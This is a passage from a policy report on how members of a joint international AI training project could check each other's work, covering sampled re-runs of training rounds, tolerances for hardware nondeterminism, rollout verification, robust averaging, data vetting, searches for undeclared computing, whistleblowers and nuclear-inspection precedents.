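If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The number of checks needed rises quickly as cheating gets rarer.

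| Share of segments that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula works for missing hardware. If a site has removed 1 per cent of its accelerators, inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers will probably find at least one missing, whether the site has 10,000 accelerators or 100,000.

Sampling is likely to catch a site that cheats often but miss one that cheats once. If one of a run's 10,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it. That may be acceptable if the site is just avoiding work, because skipping one segment saves almost nothing. It is much less acceptable if someone has altered the segment to plant a hidden flaw.

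#### What the checks would cost

The rounds of low-communication training are natural segments to repeat as a check. If five equal sites train for 100 days, with 20-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, each site completes 4,320 rounds. Repeating 300 of one site's rounds would occupy another site of the same size for about 7 days. Doing this for all five would take about 35 days of one site's time, or 7 per cent of the project's computing for the run.

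Drawing a smaller sample of 300 rounds in total from all five sites would reduce the overhead to about 1.4 per cent. But if one site had falsified 1 per cent of its rounds, the chance of catching it would fall from 95 to 45 per cent.

In basic DiLoCo, every site begins a round with the same shared weights, so the checking site already has them. It would still need the two extra numbers per weight that the first site's training procedure had built up. For a trillion weights, these total 8 terabytes, which takes nearly two hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. Storing them for all 4,320 rounds would take about 35 petabytes, so the site's operators would want to delete most of them along the way.

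In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) had the trainer submit fingerprints after each pass through the data, then delete whatever the random draw had not selected for checking. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They warn that a trainer who knows the total number of checks can safely cheat once it has seen them all. A project could avoid this by giving every round the same 7 per cent chance of a check until the end of the run.

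#### How well sampling worked in tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of small network. In one test, the trainer completed only part of the run and made up the rest. The verifier re-ran ten segments each time.

| Share of the run that was made up | Most that should pass, by the formula | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

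The results fit the formula fairly well. The 49 per cent figure comes from 45 runs of one type of network, and nearly all of the excess was due to chance in the draw. The method also rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed the direction of some weight changes or used mislabelled data. It wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the network.

They also tried to spot cheating from summary statistics, without repeating any work. One statistic measures how consistently the numbers in a gradient point the same way. If someone reverses the sign of a random fraction s of those numbers, the statistic falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its untampered value. Reversing 10 per cent cuts it to 64 per cent, and reversing 30 per cent cuts it to 16 per cent. This test takes little computation and can detect crude tampering, but no statistic they tried could distinguish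 made-up records from genuine ones much better than chance.

Their largest model had about 500,000 weights, and a trillion-weight model would be two million times larger. The formula does not depend on the model's size, but a verifier may find it easier or harder to tell a false segment from an honest one in a larger model.

### Why honest results differ

Two honest sites can run the same calculation and get slightly different answers, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

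Accelerators keep more digits than this, but different chips and programs add numbers in different orders. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A100 and H100 also round slightly differently, so reproducing a result exactly requires the same type of chip.

A tiny difference in calculation can change which word a language model produces. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares the same models on different chips. When a model's output first differed between two chips, the most likely token was typically only about 13 per cent more likely than the second. With more precise calculation, the outputs typically differed only when the two tokens' probabilities were within 0.01 per cent of each other. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too.

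#### Setting a tolerance

A verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to accept. The usual approach is to repeat work known to be honest, see how much the results vary and set the limit somewhat above that. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error in a segment as

error = distance between the re-run's final weights and the reported ones / distance the weights moved in the re-run

The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a site that did no training and handed back its starting weights. The limit for passing was ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments. For one type of network, the results varied so much that the limit reached 0.84, and a segment that was only partly genuine passed the check.

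Mixed hardware makes this harder, but a verifier can measure the variation between chips too. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set their limits from honest runs on ten GPUs and compared gradients instead of weights. They checked the whole spread of differences, because a single overall figure can hide tampering that affects only a few numbers. With the training set-up unchanged, they wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 per cent of the time. When they reused a limit after changing part of the set-up, such as the data or the checking GPU, the worst rate was 1.1 per cent.

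Their method caught every attack they tried, including skipped data, outdated updates and low-precision arithmetic. It also caught attempts to steer the model while staying close to the limit, whereas each of three earlier methods failed at least once. The checks increased the computing required by 14.3 per cent. But Su and colleagues tested only post-training, the stage that adapts a finished base model, and excluded attacks on the extra numbers that the training procedure stores.

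Even a low error rate causes false alarms when there are many checks. If each honest segment has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, there is a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A single failed check should therefore lead to a second re-run, preferably at a third site, before anyone accuses a member. If the result still looks wrong, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation or a temporary pause.

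#### Checking rollouts

A site that produces rollouts can easily cheat by running a compressed version of the model, which needs fewer accelerators and may produce text that looks much the same. Similar problems arise unintentionally at companies that serve models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which some providers of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time.

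Models choose tokens partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues had the site and the verifier use the same random numbers. The verifier feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each point. When the site was honest, the two matched on more than 98 per cent of tokens. After about 300 tokens, the method could identify a heavily compressed model almost perfectly. Checking a text also takes less computing time than writing it, because a model can read text three to five times faster than it can write it.

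Verification worked best when the verifier used the same chips and software as the site. With one mixture-of-experts model, a verifier who had to allow for both A100s and H200s could not reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. A verifier with matching equipment could detect it reliably from a few thousand tokens. A project could keep a few machines of every type its members use, which would cost little compared with the sites themselves.

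Cryptographic proofs could show with certainty what a site has computed, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

### Limiting the harm from a bad update

Re-running finds many false updates only after they have entered the shared model, so the project also needs ways to limit the harm each one does. Ordinary averaging lets a single site shift the result a lot. Suppose five sites propose to change one weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. The average is 10.8, although four of the sites proposed about 1.

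A project can limit this by capping the total size of each site's update, by taking the median (the middle value, here 1.0), or by dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging, which gives 1.03. With five sites, the median stays within the range of the honest values if no more than two sites are dishonest.

These methods can drop an honest update because it looks extreme. This may happen to a site with unusual data, such as text in a language that no other member covers, and it would waste the data that the member joined to contribute. The methods also do little against small manipulations that stay within the normal range and recur for months.

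Checking participants as they join also helps. In the public run that Avraham and colleagues organised, a gatekeeper program confirmed that each participant was using the approved software, and a monitor recorded the size of each participant's gradients. A government project would have far fewer participants and know all of them, so its staff could investigate every unusual reading. The project should also save a copy of the shared model before each merge. If a check later exposed a false update, the project could return to the last good copy and lose days of work instead of the whole run.

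### Correct work on harmful data

None of these checks catches a site that trains honestly on bad data. The verifier repeats the same steps with the same data, gets the same weights and approves them. Nguyen and colleagues caught mislabelled data only because their verifier had the correct labels. If the agreed dataset had contained the errors, the trainer and the verifier would have reached the same result.

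The project therefore has to check the data separately, ideally before training. It could approve each dataset, record its fingerprint and let sites train only on approved data. Baker and colleagues list further tests, such as tracing a random sample of texts to their sources, looking for unusual word patterns and having a capable AI model read the data for suspicious content. A careful saboteur's data might pass all of these tests, so evaluators should also test the finished model.

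When data has to stay in one country, no other site can check the work done on it by repeating that work, so the verifier would have to go to the data. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" that could serve this purpose. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the host controls everything that leaves the room, which might be only a pass or fail result.

### Six layers and three sub-problems

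Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. Each layer could verify an agreement by itself if it worked fully, so a government that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Readiness | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Signed reports from the accelerators | Some features exist, but need much stronger security | Whether members can trust the chip and its maker |
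| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Needs development | Volume of traffic; redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors and re-running | Power use, compared with work that the verifier can repeat | Needs development and testing | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report a violation | Ready | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Ready | Whether people can lie successfully |
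| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and similar sources | Already in use | Other members cannot easily check the findings |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten name three sub-problems: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They think the search for hidden chips would fail first if dangerous AI came to need less computing, since small sites are hard to find. They think the other two would hold up better, because inspectors can switch off any monitored machine they can't verify and because only a few companies make advanced chips.

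The schemes differ most on how much to rely on satellite images. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement, because a determined government could get around them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them one of the main ways to find large sites, at least when nobody is trying to hide them. Of the eight existing plans Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors but only three include re-running declared work.

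The six layers are more useful to a joint project for designing checks at its own sites, where several of the layers are already available and the project can combine cheap ones. The three sub-problems are more useful when members decide what to promise about computing outside the project, because they show which promises could be checked.

### Looking for undeclared computing

The project needs to know about its members' other computing only if it is large enough to break a specific promise, such as a promise not to train a rival model above an agreed size. Most of the members' other computing will belong to ordinary companies and universities.

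The higher that limit is, the more chips a member needs to reach it. MacAskill's draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A member would need about 386,000 H100s, drawing hundreds of megawatts, to finish a run of that size in 100 days at 30 per cent of peak speed. Under the same assumptions, reaching the MAGIC plan's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 386 H100s, which fit in one room.

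#### Chip records

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and many data centres can now train a model together. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. If these companies reported every sale, members could compare the records with what each government had declared.

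Records for chips already sold are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total.

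#### Satellites and electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site by its cooling equipment if it draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 equivalents. In the one study they rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

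Electricity records can narrow the search, since a data centre draws a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, so investigators could look at each one. Many thousands use 1 megawatt or less. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a government deliberately hid a site, investigators could not fully rule out even one with 100,000 H100 equivalents.

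In 100 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A single site too small for satellites to find is therefore unlikely to produce a rival frontier model from scratch. But it could easily run a copied model or adapt one for a new purpose, so searching for undeclared computing cannot replace protecting the weights. Low-communication training also makes the search less effective, because the methods that let members work together would let a cheat train one model across several small sites.

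#### People

Large AI projects involve many people, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. These probabilities assume that people decide independently. A government hiding a violation would also choose loyal staff and keep the group small, and AI agents could make that group even smaller.

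A member can encourage reporting by protecting the people who report. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements. They also propose regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and perhaps financial rewards. Without regular meetings, a government could easily keep people it wanted to silence away from the inspectors. Interviews can also expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal, if people's accounts do not match.

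*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. These methods cover some activities that hardware checks miss, but Scher notes that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

The project's researchers are another source of information. They come from several countries and many will have worked for the members' own laboratories, so a large secret programme is harder to staff without someone in the project hearing about it.

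### How nuclear inspectors gain access

For more than sixty years, nuclear inspectors have had to see inside sensitive plants without learning their secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires governments with full safeguards agreements to declare their nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors then count and measure samples, apply seals, review camera recordings and compare the building with its declared design. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit other places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work.

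Governments have kept some control over inspections. They can reject individual inspectors, and their officials usually accompany them. They can also arrange what the IAEA calls managed access, in which the operator covers equipment or removes documents, as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer.

In the European Union, inspectors have stronger legal powers. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gives the European Commission's inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The host government may send an official with them, but only if this does not delay them. If a plant refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection. The Commission can also impose penalties, from a warning to placing the company under outside management for up to four months. Material that a member state needs for defence is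 exempt from inspection.

Urenco's plants show how inspectors can check a site whose technology is secret. The owners did not want inspectors to study the centrifuges, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge plants agreed on a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls, but a few times a year they can ask to enter without warning and must be let in within two hours, which is too little time to rebuild the pipework.

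An AI project could write much of this into its treaty. It could use Euratom's access rule for its own sites and the IAEA's managed access for members' other data centres, where inspectors would count racks without seeing the owners' screens. Two hours' notice would be short enough for counting accelerators, since nobody can move thousands of them in that time, but too long for checking software, which an operator can change in seconds.

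An inspector who misses a visit can still weigh the uranium next month, but an hour of computing leaves only records, so the site has to create them at the time and store them where it can't change or delete them. This makes fingerprints and continuous monitoring more important for AI than for nuclear fuel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that even the IAEA is adding more round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections.

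### What a project could install now

A project that started today could count its machines, film the exits, and use one scheduler and one set of approved software at every site. It could share the scheduler's records with all members in real time and station inspectors from at least two other members at each site. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night takes about ten people, so five sites would need about 50. At $200,000 each per year, they would cost $10 million a year, a small amount compared with the hundreds of millions spent on a training run. Protecting whistleblowers would require rules and a trusted office, but no new technology.

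From the first day, the project should also fingerprint checkpoints and save a random sample of them, even if its methods for comparing them are still crude. Better methods could later expose an old violation, and a site would have to consider that risk before cheating.

Re-running needs to be tested on much larger models before members could penalise anyone based on its results. The most useful experiment would be to train a model with several billion weights across the project's real sites, which use different chips, while a separate team secretly falsifies some of the work. That would show how wide the tolerances have to be and how often honest sites fail the check. The same trial could test whether medians or trimmed averages harm the model when the sites hold different data.

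Network recorders and trustworthy reports from chips will take longer. The draft treaty would have inspectors switch off any chips they cannot verify and keep checking that those chips stay off. A project among partners could take the milder step of keeping a doubtful site out of the training of shared weights and giving it work that others can check easily, such as programming rollouts that an automatic test can mark right or wrong.
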